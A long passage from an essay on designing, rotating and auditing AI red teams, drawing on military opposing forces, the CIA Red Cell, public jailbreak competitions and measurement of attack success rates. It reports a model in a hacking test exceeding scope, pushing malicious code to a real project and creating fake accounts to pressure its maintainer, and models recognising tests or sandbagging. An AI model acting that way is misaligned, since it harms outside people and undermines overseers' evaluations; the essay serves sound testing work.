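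The limits on accounts and patience make a large difference. Suppose the agent wrongly approves 5 per cent of the group's requests, each with the same independent chance. With eight accounts and two refusals allowed on each, the group can take 16 refusals. The agent gives on average 5 approvals for every 95 refusals, so the group can expect 16 × 5/95, or about 0.84, approvals before it runs out of accounts. At £80 each, that is about £67, so the group would probably try another shop.

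A team without those limits might make 1,000 requests, get 50 refunds and report a loss of £4,000, even though the agent's error rate is the same. But if the fraudsters could get 80 accounts instead of eight, their expected takings would rise tenfold, to about £670. Larkfield should therefore prioritise finding better evidence of how many accounts these groups can get, since an error in that number would change the conclusion.

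If the red team had been told only to "make the model misbehave", one tester might have tried to get an insult, another the agent's private instructions, and a third a refund. Their combined success rate would not have described any particular kind of attacker. Nobody could have shown that the instruction was out of date either, because it contains no claim about real attackers that evidence could contradict. The testers might still have found faults worth fixing, but Larkfield could not have used their results to estimate how much money it was likely to lose.

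### Dating, sourcing and retiring briefs

Every line of a brief needs a date, a source, and a label marking it as evidence, inference or assumption. The date should be when the events happened, because a report published last week may describe crimes from two years ago. Larkfield's fraud records and the laboratories' misuse reports cover only people who were caught.

A red team's earlier results are not evidence of what criminals do. If testers often succeed with an approach and the next brief lists it as typical of fraudsters, the team will imitate itself. After a few rounds, the brief could look well sourced and still describe an unrealistic attacker.

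An expiry date forces a review of the brief, but some events should trigger one sooner. Larkfield's analyst should reopen the brief if the agent gains a new power, such as issuing gift cards, if a new case contradicts a line in the brief, or if a cheap new tool gives unskilled groups new abilities.

Once a brief expires, the team should stop using it to estimate what fraudsters could achieve. It can keep the old attacks to check that repaired faults stay repaired. Larkfield should also keep each old version of the brief, with a note of who changed what and why. If someone cuts the fraudsters' accounts in the brief from eight to two just after the product team complains, the note should cite new evidence about fraudsters.

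### Keeping some attacks unbriefed

Even a well-sourced brief can lead all the testers to look in the same place. A programme should reserve some attempts for testers who have no assigned attacker and can try whatever they like within the safety rules. Banks can include something similar, called Scenario X, but the rules allow at most one per test and don't require any. An AI programme also needs a minimum, because managers who want a tidy forecast will be tempted to cut the unbriefed work first.

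There is no established figure for the share of attempts that unbriefed testers should make. A fifth would be a reasonable start, and the team could raise it if those testers keep finding serious faults that the briefed testers miss.

The team should report the two sets of results separately. Suppose 800 briefed attempts produce 16 successes, a rate of 2 per cent, and 200 unbriefed attempts produce 30, a rate of 15 per cent. The combined rate of 4.6 per cent would mostly reflect how the team had divided its time, and it would fall if the team did less unbriefed work. The 2 per cent rate is an estimate for the group described in the brief. The analyst should examine the fault behind each of the 30 unbriefed successes, and ask who could have done the same and whether that person needs a brief.

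## Rotating the attackers

Testers who work without a brief still tend to return to attacks that have worked for them before, so a programme needs to change its attackers as well as their instructions.

- Individual people. Newcomers haven't learned the team's habits, so they make it less predictable. If they know the kind of attacker they are playing, they also reduce mirror-imaging.
- Whole teams. An outside team brings different habits. It also helps against capture, provided the blue side doesn't choose it, pay it or decide whether to invite it back.
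- Personas. Switching between kinds of attacker stops the blue side from preparing for only one, but the same testers may play them all with the same assumptions.
- The models that act as automated attackers, and the stored attacks they start from. Changing these makes automated attacks less repetitive.

None of these fixes doctrinal drift on its own. The National Training Center's Soviet-style regiment kept playing the same enemy even as its soldiers rotated in and out.

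### How Blackhorse replaced 1,000 people a year

In the late 1990s Blackhorse lost about 40 per cent of its people every year, so it had to train about 1,000 new soldiers and sergeants. According to Rosenberger, the brigades it fought had the same turnover. He thought the most important difference between them was Blackhorse's tests, which both leaders and new soldiers had to pass.

The tests included written and oral exams, apprenticeships and practical demonstrations. Platoon leaders had to show that they could run the battle drills and direct supporting fire. The chief of staff had to play out a plan against the enemy's likely moves, and even the regiment's commander had to prove that he could read the ground. Anyone who failed to meet a standard retrained until they met it. Rosenberger contrasted this with the rest of the Army, which did not check that officers could do battalion and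 brigade staff jobs before appointing them.

The system kept the regiment formidable but probably also preserved its habits. The people who set and marked the exams had learned from the same three manuals, and apprentices learn the routes their teachers prefer. A regiment could take in 1,000 people a year this way and get very few new ideas from them. Rosenberger does not discuss this drawback, since he was explaining how the regiment won.

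An AI red team risks the same thing if it gives newcomers its library of past attacks on their first day. It could instead teach them the safety rules, let them attack the product for two weeks, and then show them the library. It could also certify them by having them find flaws that engineers have planted in a copy of the product, which tests their skill but leaves the choice of methods to them.

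### What 40 per cent turnover means

Suppose 40 per cent of a team leaves at the end of each year and everyone is equally likely to go. The share of the original members remaining after *t* years is 0.6^*t*, which is 60 per cent after one year, 36 per cent after two and about 22 per cent after three. The average stay is 1/0.4, or 2.5 years. Dividing the team's size by its yearly arrivals gives the same answer. For example, a regiment of 2,500 that takes in 1,000 people a year keeps each person for an average of 2.5 years.

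A few people stay much longer than average. If 40 per cent left each year, about 3 per cent (0.6⁷) would remain after seven years. Captain Thomas, who ran Blackhorse's information warfare section in 2026, had been there that long. If the longest-serving members write the exams and choose the plans, their habits can persist through many changes of staff. A programme should therefore look at who has stayed longest as well as how many people leave.

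Fast turnover also means that more of the team is still learning. If 40 per cent of the team is replaced each year and newcomers take three months to become useful, about 10 per cent of the team is still learning at any time (0.4 × 0.25). If newcomers take a year, the figure is 40 per cent.

There is little evidence about how long an AI red teamer needs to become good at the job. Zenko, who interviewed more than 200 people for his book on red teams, told a Council on Foreign Relations audience that the US Army's red team school ran courses of two, nine and sixteen weeks. The time students took to become good at the job may have been different.

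He also passed on a story suggesting that red teamers need very little time to learn the job. A retired general who ran the UK Ministry of Defence's red team said his best red teamer was a 20-year-old American student who worked there for one summer. She didn't know people's ranks and told senior officials things nobody else would, and they changed their plans for a defence white paper. But she was questioning documents, and learning to attack an agent that uses a dozen software tools probably takes longer.

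### Two years in the CIA's Red Cell

The CIA set up its Red Cell just after the September 2001 attacks. The agency's director, George Tenet, wanted analysts who would tell him things others didn't and make senior officials uncomfortable. Zenko has variously put the original group at six or seven people and at about ten. His article, reproduced on the blog Isegoria, describes a mix of junior and senior analysts, including one from the National Security Agency, and a CIA case officer. The group deliberately included no terrorism experts and only one Middle East specialist, because people who have studied a subject for years may be the least likely to see it differently.

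The cell later grew to 12 or 13 people from across the intelligence agencies. Zenko said in a conference call, published as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Team*, that they served for two years on average and then went back to their normal jobs. At that rate, a cell of 12 replaces six people a year, which is faster than Blackhorse. Clement, in the CIA's journal, describes a cell made up mainly of CIA analysts, joined over the years by some from other agencies on temporary tours. Mark Henshaw, a former member, served for three years, according to WORLD's *Red Cell insider*.

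Zenko advises that "nobody should red team forever". He argues that people who work together gradually come to think alike, and that permanent red teamers lose touch with what the rest of the organisation is doing. He also describes an Israeli military intelligence unit whose members must argue against the current plan or accepted view. They find the work exhausting and last no more than two or three years.

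All this comes from interviews, and Zenko does not compare units that rotate quickly with units that don't. Short tours also left two of the Red Cell's problems unsolved. Zenko told another Council on Foreign Relations audience that readers came to expect unusual ideas from the cell and grew used to them. New analysts could do little about that while their memos carried the same label. Carmen Medina, a senior CIA analyst, thought the early cell was too male and too white and lacked perspectives from developing countries, which similar replacements would not have supplied.

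Short tours may make capture worse, because the analysts will soon work again for people they have criticised. Zenko's favourite red teamers, such as the summer student or a colonel who knows he will never become a general, don't have this problem. An AI company that borrows engineers for its red team could reduce the pressure by promising to move them to a different product afterwards.

Departing members also take their knowledge of the team's methods with them. Zenko says hackers often start by breaking into systems and move to defending them as they get older. That experience helps defenders understand attacks, but the red team should change its favourite methods when a member becomes a defender.

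### Competitions and bounties

Public competitions can provide far more new attackers than hiring. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that the company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make AI agents break their rules, and more than 62,000 of those attempts succeeded. The competition included 22 models and 44 scenarios, and the organisers added new targets every week.

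The prize fund was $171,800, or about $2.80 for each successful attack, excluding the cost of running the event. No ordinary red team could buy so many attempts so cheaply. Some of the attacks also worked on two models that were not in the competition, so the sponsors learned more than how to fix the original 22.

But the 62,000 successes came from fewer distinct ideas, because many contestants reused templates, changing only the harmful task. One template worked on 58 per cent of the target behaviours for one of Google's models and 33 per cent for models from Cohere and Meta. Finding such a template is useful, since a criminal could reuse it just as easily, but further copies add no new kind of attack to a red team's list.

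The prizes may have encouraged copying, because some rewarded speed and the number of successes. The organisers also paid for being the first to break a model, which gave people a reason to look for something new. Other contests reward skills that criminals don't need. Huntr, which runs hacking contests, offered one in which people had to make a support agent reveal its tools. It banned automated attacks and ranked the winners by how short their prompts were, although a criminal could automate attacks and use long prompts.

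Better scoring can make contestants behave more like real attackers. In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian (2026) reports on a later Gray Swan competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. It mainly tested whether somebody could hijack an agent without its user noticing, which matters to a criminal who wants to keep the stolen money. No model withstood every attack.

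According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan held this kind of competition six times between late 2025 and August 2026. If the same people keep winning, the sponsors in effect have another permanent team with its own habits. They could check whether this is happening by publishing how many of each round's successful contestants had also succeeded in earlier rounds.

A bug bounty pays people for reporting a flaw, usually in a product already in use. GReverse's *OpenAI Puts $25K Bounty on Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI would pay up to $25,000 for a critical flaw in its agents. At its average rate, the 2025 competition paid that much for about 9,000 successful attacks. The large reward gives someone a reason to spend weeks on one difficult attack, while a prize for quantity favours easy ones. But bounty hunters choose what to work on, so a product that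 nobody finds interesting may get no attention.

Both methods risk leaks. In the 2025 competition, the sponsors let strangers attack some unreleased models, though the organisers hid the models' names. A contestant can also keep or sell a working attack. Developers can limit the damage by offering a copy of the product with dummy data and fixing serious flaws before anyone publishes the details.

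### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies switched off some outside safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic found o3 the best behaved of the four OpenAI models it tested, and the other three more willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. OpenAI (2025) replied that these findings broadly matched work it was already doing. It saw more novelty in Anthropic's tests of less common subjects, such as whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour, which went beyond its own priorities.

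The exchange rotated the tests more than the attackers. For one test, OpenAI took conversations in which people had made particular OpenAI models break their instructions, and replayed the messages unchanged to Claude. Claude did well, which OpenAI said was to be expected because the attacks were aimed at its own models. A human team that could respond to Claude's answers might have had much more success.

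OpenAI also warned that each company knew its own models far better than the other's, so the results could not be compared exactly. Still, a rival has little reason to overlook a weakness, which is an advantage over a team whose colleagues built the product. That advantage would shrink if the companies went easy on each other, expecting the same in return.

### What newcomers add and what they lack

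*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a study by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues for the research institute Data & Society and a partner organisation, draws on interviews with 26 people and observations of three public red teaming events. The researchers found that testers with too little familiarity don't know where to look, while those with too much become complacent and keep looking for known kinds of failure.

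Newcomers often know things that AI specialists don't. At one event, a community college student asked a model about her small home town in India, which she said even Google had no information about, and got only a general answer. A doctor with experience of AI explained that models can do well on medical exam questions that don't reflect what doctors do, so a practising doctor has a better idea of where a model would fail. This kind of knowledge is especially useful for imitating an attacker from a particular profession or culture.

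People brought in as attackers often lack skill and time. One participant rated most people at a Tulsa event "level zero to level one" and thought the organisers had tried to teach them too much at once. An AI specialist complained that companies were recruiting people with no relevant training and treating their findings as valid. Another interviewee said that people paid per task rush to finish and collect the money. Anthropic had seen this when crowdworkers wrote a single template and filled it in with different words. It also found that public events tend to identify general types of harm rather than detailed threats.

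Experts a company hires for a particular test can probe more deeply. OpenAI has a network of outside specialists for this, but such people are expensive to recruit and train. One academic who had worked for several companies said she got better at testing with every model. However, companies rarely told outside testers what they had done about the findings, which makes it harder for testers to learn which findings mattered.

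Some hired testers avoided telling the company about a safety issue because they might later want to discuss it publicly and were afraid of breaking their confidentiality agreement. Developers could avoid this by stating in the agreement which subjects testers may discuss publicly and when.

Singh and colleagues did not count the flaws that newcomers and specialists found, so their study can't show which mix of the two works best. Most of their interviews also date from 2023, when testers mainly attacked chatbots. A newcomer may find an agent that works with many files and tools harder to attack than a chatbot.

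### Changing personas and automated attackers

The order of the personas can matter. Steve Elson, a former Navy SEAL, told Zenko that SEALs who attacked a site with overwhelming force taught its defenders very little, because the defenders gave up. The SEALs learned to begin with a simple attack, let the defenders improve, and return with a stronger one. An AI red team that wants to train the staff who watch for misuse could start with a careless fraudster and work up to an organised group. If the team is helping to decide whether to release a product, it should use every persona before the release.

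Skilled testers may also have to prove that a weaker persona could do what they did. Zenko describes National Security Agency hackers who broke into military networks, after which the defenders told them that no ordinary attacker was that good. The hackers responded by buying malicious software on the open web and showing with screenshots that they had used it.

With automated attackers, a developer can find out which change helps. In an invented example, the old attacker model starts from the old stored attacks and finds 20 kinds of successful attack. The developer then gives three other arrangements the same number of attempts, and repeats the original run to see how much the results vary by chance.

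| Attacker model | Starting attacks | Kinds not among the first 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Old, run again | Old | 2 |
| New | Old | 3 |
| Old | New | 9 |
| New | New | 12 |

Replacing only the model uncovers three new kinds of attack, but repeating the old run uncovers two, so the difference could easily be luck. Using new starting attacks makes a much larger difference, so a developer who rotated only the model would have gained almost nothing. Repeating each run several times would make the comparison more reliable.

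Choosing a new attacker model from a different developer may help. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found that models from the same company tended to have the same weaknesses. It examined them as targets, so it is a guess that they also attack in similar ways. Rotation has fewer downsides with models than with people, because the developer can keep a copy of the old attacker and run it again at any time.

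### A schedule for a team of ten

A team of ten could have four core members who serve for four years and six others who serve for two. If their terms are staggered, one core member and three others leave each year. That is 40 per cent turnover and an average stay of 2.5 years, the same as Blackhorse's. But nobody stays beyond four years. If members left at random at the same rate, about 13 per cent of the original team would remain after four years, and some would stay much longer.

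The core members keep the records, teach the safety rules and know which engineers to call. They should not approve every attack plan, because then everyone on the team will adopt their habits.

| What changes | When | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Core members | One a year | Judgement. Blackhorse shows that training can preserve skill through high turnover, but not that four years is the right term. |
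| Other testers | Three a year | The CIA's Red Cell had two-year stays on average. Nobody has shown that these work better than longer ones. |
| Outside team | A test every year, with a new team after two tests | Outsiders have found many attacks that worked. The interval is a judgement. |
| Public competition or bounty | Once a year, on a copy with dummy data | The 2025 competition shows how many attacks a crowd can find. The interval is a judgement. |
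| Personas | When a brief expires, with different testers playing them each time | Judgement |
| Automated attackers' starting attacks | Before every major test, keeping the old set for comparison | Experiments show that defences can stop a fixed set and fail against new attacks. |
| Automated attackers' models | When a trial shows that a new model finds more | Judgement |

Somebody other than the product's managers should choose the outside team, which should start without the permanent team's attack library. A small company may not be able to afford a yearly outside test. It could instead trade testers with another company for two weeks, provided that the visiting testers attack the product afresh and don't just replay their old tests.

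The programme should adjust the rotation schedule to its results. If most of an outside team's successful attacks are kinds the permanent team has never found, the programme should bring in new testers sooner or recruit from different backgrounds. If the permanent team keeps missing flaws it found two years earlier, testers are probably leaving before they can pass on what they know, and longer terms would help.

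## Auditing the attackers

A red team can follow its rotation schedule perfectly and still not resemble anyone who would attack the product, so someone outside the team has to compare it with real attackers. The US Army has had a formal procedure for inspecting its OPFOR units since the early 2000s, although the procedure tests less than one might expect.

### How the Army accredits its OPFOR

Under the Department of the Army's 2018 regulation, TRADOC accredits the training centres every two years. Its inspectors look at the staff who coach visiting units, the lasers and other training equipment, the buildings, the use of resources, and the OPFOR and its surroundings, including the civilians on the battlefield. They check the OPFOR and its surroundings every year.

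The regulation requires an OPFOR to be the best trained adversary force in the world, to give visitors the hardest fight they can have short of war, and to be capable of defeating them. It also requires equipment that reproduces what modern enemy units can do, and adherence to the general doctrine in the Army's TC 7-100 manuals. Much of this standard concerns how hard the OPFOR is to fight, and the parts about resembling a real enemy rely heavily on the Army's own description of that enemy.

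TRADOC was an outsider in one respect, because a different command runs the centres in California and Louisiana and supplies their OPFOR units. But TRADOC supplied the models of the enemy that those units followed, and its intelligence staff worked on both the models and the accreditation. An inspector could easily notice that Blackhorse had stopped following the manual, but he was less well placed to notice errors in it because his own command had written it.

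The arrangement dates from late 2001, when TRADOC (2001) described it in slides. TRADOC defined accreditation as certifying that an institution's staff, administration, operations and logistics are adequate to support training. It wanted its new inspectors to wear a "white hat", helping to solve problems as well as reporting them. People probably tell helpful inspectors more, but these inspectors may also find it harder to fail anyone.

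There appears to be no published study of whether accreditation makes an OPFOR more realistic. GAO's 1999 review came before accreditation began, but it gives an idea of the problems inspectors ought to find. TRADOC had announced a new model of the enemy in 1994, yet five years later the centres in California and Germany were still mostly using a Soviet model from the 1970s. Because visiting units were arriving less prepared, the centres also limited the OPFOR's mines, artillery and chemical weapons. They capped the number of vehicles its scouts could destroy with artillery at night, so that the visitors had enough left to attack in the morning. An Army official told GAO that many commanders went home with too high an opinion of their units.

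GAO also recommended that the Army measure whether the centres were achieving their aims. It later closed the recommendation as implemented, citing an extensive data collection system at the National Training Center. The closing note does not describe any measure of results, and the Army had not finished linking the centres' data.

Participants at the Army's 2024 OPFOR conference identified gaps in drones and electronic warfare, which offer a small test of the yearly inspections. Either the inspectors missed these gaps, or they reported them and nobody supplied the equipment. Outsiders would need the inspection reports to know which happened.

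A standards catalogue still listed the Department of the Army's 2018 edition as current in mid-2026, so TRADOC is still formally responsible for accreditation. Its successor, T2COM, has presumably inherited that role. According to the U.S. Army's *Transformation and Training Command activated*, the new command designs, develops and trains the Army's forces. If it also accredits the OPFOR, the same headquarters will design the force, describe the enemy and judge whether the OPFOR is realistic.

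An AI company can avoid some of this overlap by giving two people different jobs. One reads the red team's logs to check whether the testers followed their brief. The other, who did not help write the brief, looks for new evidence that it describes the wrong attacker.

### What an attack success rate measures

An auditor of an AI red team will probably start with its attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many comparisons of these rates don't support the conclusions researchers draw from them.

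They treat the rate as an estimate of a probability. That probability has no definite value until the testers specify what counts as success, what harmful goals the attackers have and in what proportions, what the attackers know and can use, and how to combine repeated tries. Two rates that differ on these points may measure different things. Comparing them is like comparing the share of patients alive after two years on one drug with the share alive after three years on another, where adding more patients would not make the shares comparable.

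One study reported an 89 per cent success rate for its new attack and 31 per cent for an established one. The new attack got 392 answers to each harmful request and used the most promising, while the established attack got one answer. If a single try works 1 per cent of the time, at least one of 392 independent tries will work about 98 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁹²).

Chouldechova and colleagues also sent a Llama 2 model 160 supposedly harmful requests without any jailbreak. They sent each request 50 times, at a setting that makes the model's answers more random, and got at least one answer judged a success for 83 per cent of the requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier comparison had scored 88 per cent against the same model. The two figures came from different judges, so the gap is only approximate, but much of the jailbreak's apparent success may have come from repeated tries. Llama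 2 is an old model, but repeating a request raises the chance of at least one success in the same way with newer models.

Some of the 160 requests weren't harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten about political activities, the researchers thought only one would clearly break OpenAI's rules if a model answered it, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A model could therefore get a bad score for giving a useful answer.

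The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded, often another language model, can also mislead. If *a* is the true success rate, the average measured rate is

*T* × *a* + *F* × (1 − *a*),

where *T* is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and *F* is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems both truly succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80 per cent of the answers from each. The measured rates are nevertheless 60 and 46 per cent. This happens if the judge has *T* = 0.9 and *F* = 0.3 for one system, and *T* = 0.76 and *F* = 0.16 for the other. They therefore recommend checking the judge separately on each system and each kind of attack.

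Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming that only looks for examples of failure, since it isn't used to estimate how often failures happen. When a team does publish failure rates, they warn, many errors in those rates can't be corrected later without detailed records of the team's attempts.

### Reweighting the results

Even a team with a perfect judge can give a misleading rate if it plays the wrong mixture of attackers. In this invented example, the company estimated the mixture of real attackers from the cases it caught.

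| Attacker | Share of team's attempts | Success rate | Share of real attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 70% | 30% | 10% |
| Novice | 20% | 5% | 85% |
| Insider | 10% | 50% | 5% |

The team's overall success rate is 0.70 × 30 + 0.20 × 5 + 0.10 × 50, or 27 per cent. With the real attackers' shares, it is 0.10 × 30 + 0.85 × 5 + 0.05 × 50, or 9.75 per cent. The rates differ only because the mixture of attackers changed, since the product is equally secure in both calculations.

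The lower figure is less certain than it looks. If the team made 200 attempts, testers playing novices made only 40 of them, and two of those succeeded. The true novice rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 17 per cent, which would put the overall rate between about 6 and 20 per cent. If the team made 400 novice attempts and 20 succeeded, the overall range would narrow to about 8 to 12 per cent. Reweighting also can't correct for testers who play novices unrealistically. If they are experts who can't forget what they know, the 5 per cent is already too high.

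The mixture of real attackers is even harder to establish, because the company sees only those it catches. Suppose its monitors detect 80 per cent of novices' attempts, 20 per cent of experts' and 10 per cent of insiders'. Dividing each share in the last column by its detection rate, and scaling the results to total 100 per cent, gives a true mixture of about 52 per cent novices, 24 per cent experts and 24 per cent insiders. The overall success rate is then about 22 per cent, much closer to the team's original figure, so the company would have been wrong to find the 9.75 per cent reassuring.

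Accounting for harm can change the conclusion again. Suppose a successful novice costs the company £100, an expert £5,000 and an insider £50,000. Under the company's original estimate of the mix of attackers, the average loss per attempt is £1,404, and insiders cause almost 90 per cent of it.

Suppose the company moves some staff from watching its own employees to watching customers. The novices' success rate falls from 5 to 1 per cent, but the insiders' rises from 50 to 60 per cent. The overall success rate falls from 9.75 to 6.85 per cent while the average loss rises to about £1,651, so a manager who looked only at the success rate would approve a change that made the company worse off.

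The company should therefore publish the rate for each kind of attacker, along with the mixture it assumes. Readers who disagree with the mixture can then substitute their own.

### When the model recognises the test

All these calculations assume that a model responds to a tester as it would to a real attacker. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives reason to doubt this. It reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's most capable public model, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

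A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it. How often it considers this in ordinary use also matters. If a model did so during 96 per cent of tests and 90 per cent of ordinary jobs, it could hardly tell them apart. If it did so during only 2 per cent of ordinary jobs, its good behaviour in tests would be much weaker evidence about its behaviour elsewhere.

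A model that suspects a test may behave better, which leads red teams to underestimate the danger, but it may also behave worse if it concludes that nobody real can get hurt. In July 2026 AISI gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The test had internet access, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, as AISI (2026) describes it, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, though no harm resulted.

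Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They advise treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

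That seems right, because a model's stated belief may not have caused its behaviour. This also makes improvements hard to interpret. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but said more often that they were being tested. They may have become better behaved, or better at recognising this kind of test, or both.

One response is to make tests look more like ordinary use. A team could pair each test record with a record of real work, with the private details removed, and ask a separate model which is the test and why. If the model is right 95 times out of 100 because every file in the test has the same date, the team can vary the dates and try again.

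This method is limited because it teaches the team to fool one judge. The tested model may notice different clues, and a record can look authentic even though no real attacker would have made the requests in it. A better measure is whether realism changes the result. For example, a team could make 1,000 attempts in its usual test and repeat them in a more realistic version. If 40 succeed in the first and 90 in the second, the usual test missed more than half of the successful attacks. If the numbers are the same, recognising a test may not change the model's behaviour, or the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

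Realism can also be dangerous. AISI had allowed internet access so that the model would have the tools a real attacker has. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident, then tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. These changes protect people outside the test, but a more restricted network may give the model another clue that it is being tested.

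### Can outsiders tell the team from real attackers?

People can sort records too. Larkfield, the invented shop whose brief described a small fraud group, could mix 30 of its red team's attempts with 30 real frauds and ask investigators from another company to sort them. The investigators shouldn't know how many of each there are. If they were guessing, they would get about 30 right, and 38 or more only about 3 per cent of the time. A score of 50 would mean the team's attempts look noticeably different from real frauds.

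The investigators' reasons would be more useful than their score. They might notice that real fraudsters ask about delivery before they mention a refund, a habit the team could copy. Or they might notice that all the team's orders were for the same kettle, which would show only that Larkfield had prepared the records badly.

A team could pass this test by copying old frauds, so passing doesn't show that it can invent new ones. It could also pass with the wrong mixture of attackers, since the investigators judge one record at a time. The real records all come from frauds that Larkfield caught, so a team that perfectly imitated Larkfield's most careful fraudsters might fail.

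### Looking back from incidents

After each real attack, Larkfield can check whether its red team had tried something similar. Suppose it confirms ten new frauds. If the team had never tried anything like six of them, its brief may be too narrow. If it had tried something like two others and failed, somebody should find out what the fraudsters did differently. If it had succeeded with the last two, the team did its job but the shop failed to fix the fault.

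Somebody outside the team should decide what counts as similar, preferably before seeing the incident. Otherwise, almost any attempt to get a refund could count as a warning about almost any refund fraud.

This check is unfair to a good team. When the team finds a fault and the engineers fix it, no incident follows, so the team's best work isn't counted. A team that had prevented every attack it thought of would get no credit, because the only attacks left to occur would be ones it hadn't foreseen. Larkfield should therefore count the repairs as well.

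Neither blind sorting nor looking back can reveal anything about attacks that nobody detected. AISI faced the same problem when it built a monitor to catch models cheating in its tests. To estimate how much cheating the monitor missed, AISI ran it on examples that people had already identified. AISI still treats the monitor's totals as a minimum, which is sensible because the known examples may be easier to spot than the unknown ones.

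Larkfield could do better by choosing some ordinary refunds at random and investigating each one thoroughly. If 2 of 500 unsuspected refunds were fraudulent, and the agent pays 50,000 such refunds a year, about 200 frauds would go undetected each year. Because this estimate is based on only two cases, the true number could plausibly be from about 25 to 700. Even the low end might be enough to show that the caught fraudsters are a poor guide to the rest. But the investigators would still miss any fraud that looks honest after they investigate it.

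### Planting weaknesses

Engineers plant known faults in a copy of the product without telling the red team what they are, then count how many the team finds. This can test whether the team finds faults it does not normally look for, which the estimate of new kinds of attack cannot do.

Suppose the auditors plant 20 faults and the team finds 14 of them, or 70 per cent, along with 35 real faults. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, there are about 50 real faults in total (35/0.7), and the team has missed about 15. With only 20 planted faults, the team's true detection rate could be roughly 50 to 85 per cent, so it could have missed as few as 6 real faults or as many as 35.

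The weak point is the assumption that planted faults are as hard to find as real ones. Engineers can plant only faults they can imagine, and a team with the same training will probably imagine them too. If the planted faults are easier to find, the estimate will be too low. Some planted faults should therefore come from people with a different background, or from old faults in other companies' products.

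Planted faults can also check how well testers play their personas. Engineers could plant a fault that nobody could reasonably find without reading the design documents. If testers playing an outsider keep finding it, they are using knowledge the outsider would not have.

Methods can be tested in the same way as people. In December 2025, AISI reported an auditing game that compared ten ways of detecting sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. The organisers of an auditing game know the right answer in each case, but a method that succeeds in the game may still fail on a model that nobody has prepared for the purpose.

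### What companies leave out

An outside auditor can do little of this without records, and AI companies publish few details of their testing. At CSET's December 2024 workshop, participants from universities, government and companies wanted more openness. They recognised that companies have reasons for secrecy, such as protecting proprietary information and not revealing how they look for weaknesses. But secrecy makes it harder to agree on good practice or to establish that one system has been tested better than another.

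CSET also warned that readers often mistake red teaming for an assurance of safety. A company's predictions about harm determine whom it recruits and what they test, and its testers may resemble neither ordinary users nor skilled criminals. If the company doesn't write those predictions down, an auditor can't tell whether it considered an untested danger and judged it unlikely, or never thought of it.

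Some of CSET's suggestions would make results easier to interpret. Testers could attack the model both with and without its safeguards, which would show how much protection the safeguards add. A company could also use a limited release to learn how ordinary people use the product, though criminals may not join, or may behave well if they do.

Another suggestion is to measure how much the text of a successful attack has to change from one version of a model to the next. This is easy to calculate but could mislead about how much effort the attack took. An attacker might spend a month finding the one word that makes an attack work, or get a chatbot to rewrite a whole page in seconds.

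Making companies legally liable for harm might encourage them to test more, but CSET points out that the harm is hard to quantify and that liability might not make companies more open. It might even make them more cautious about writing things down, since a record of a known fault could help someone sue them.

Companies could publish much of this information without helping attackers. A useful public record would include the date of the brief, the number of attempts and successes for each kind of attacker, the number of tries allowed for each goal, the rule for success and the judge's error rates. It would also include the constraint log, minus any entries that would reveal an unrepaired weakness. Companies could share the attacks themselves with an auditor in confidence. The auditor should choose which ones to examine, because a company could leave out attempts it didn't want to explain.
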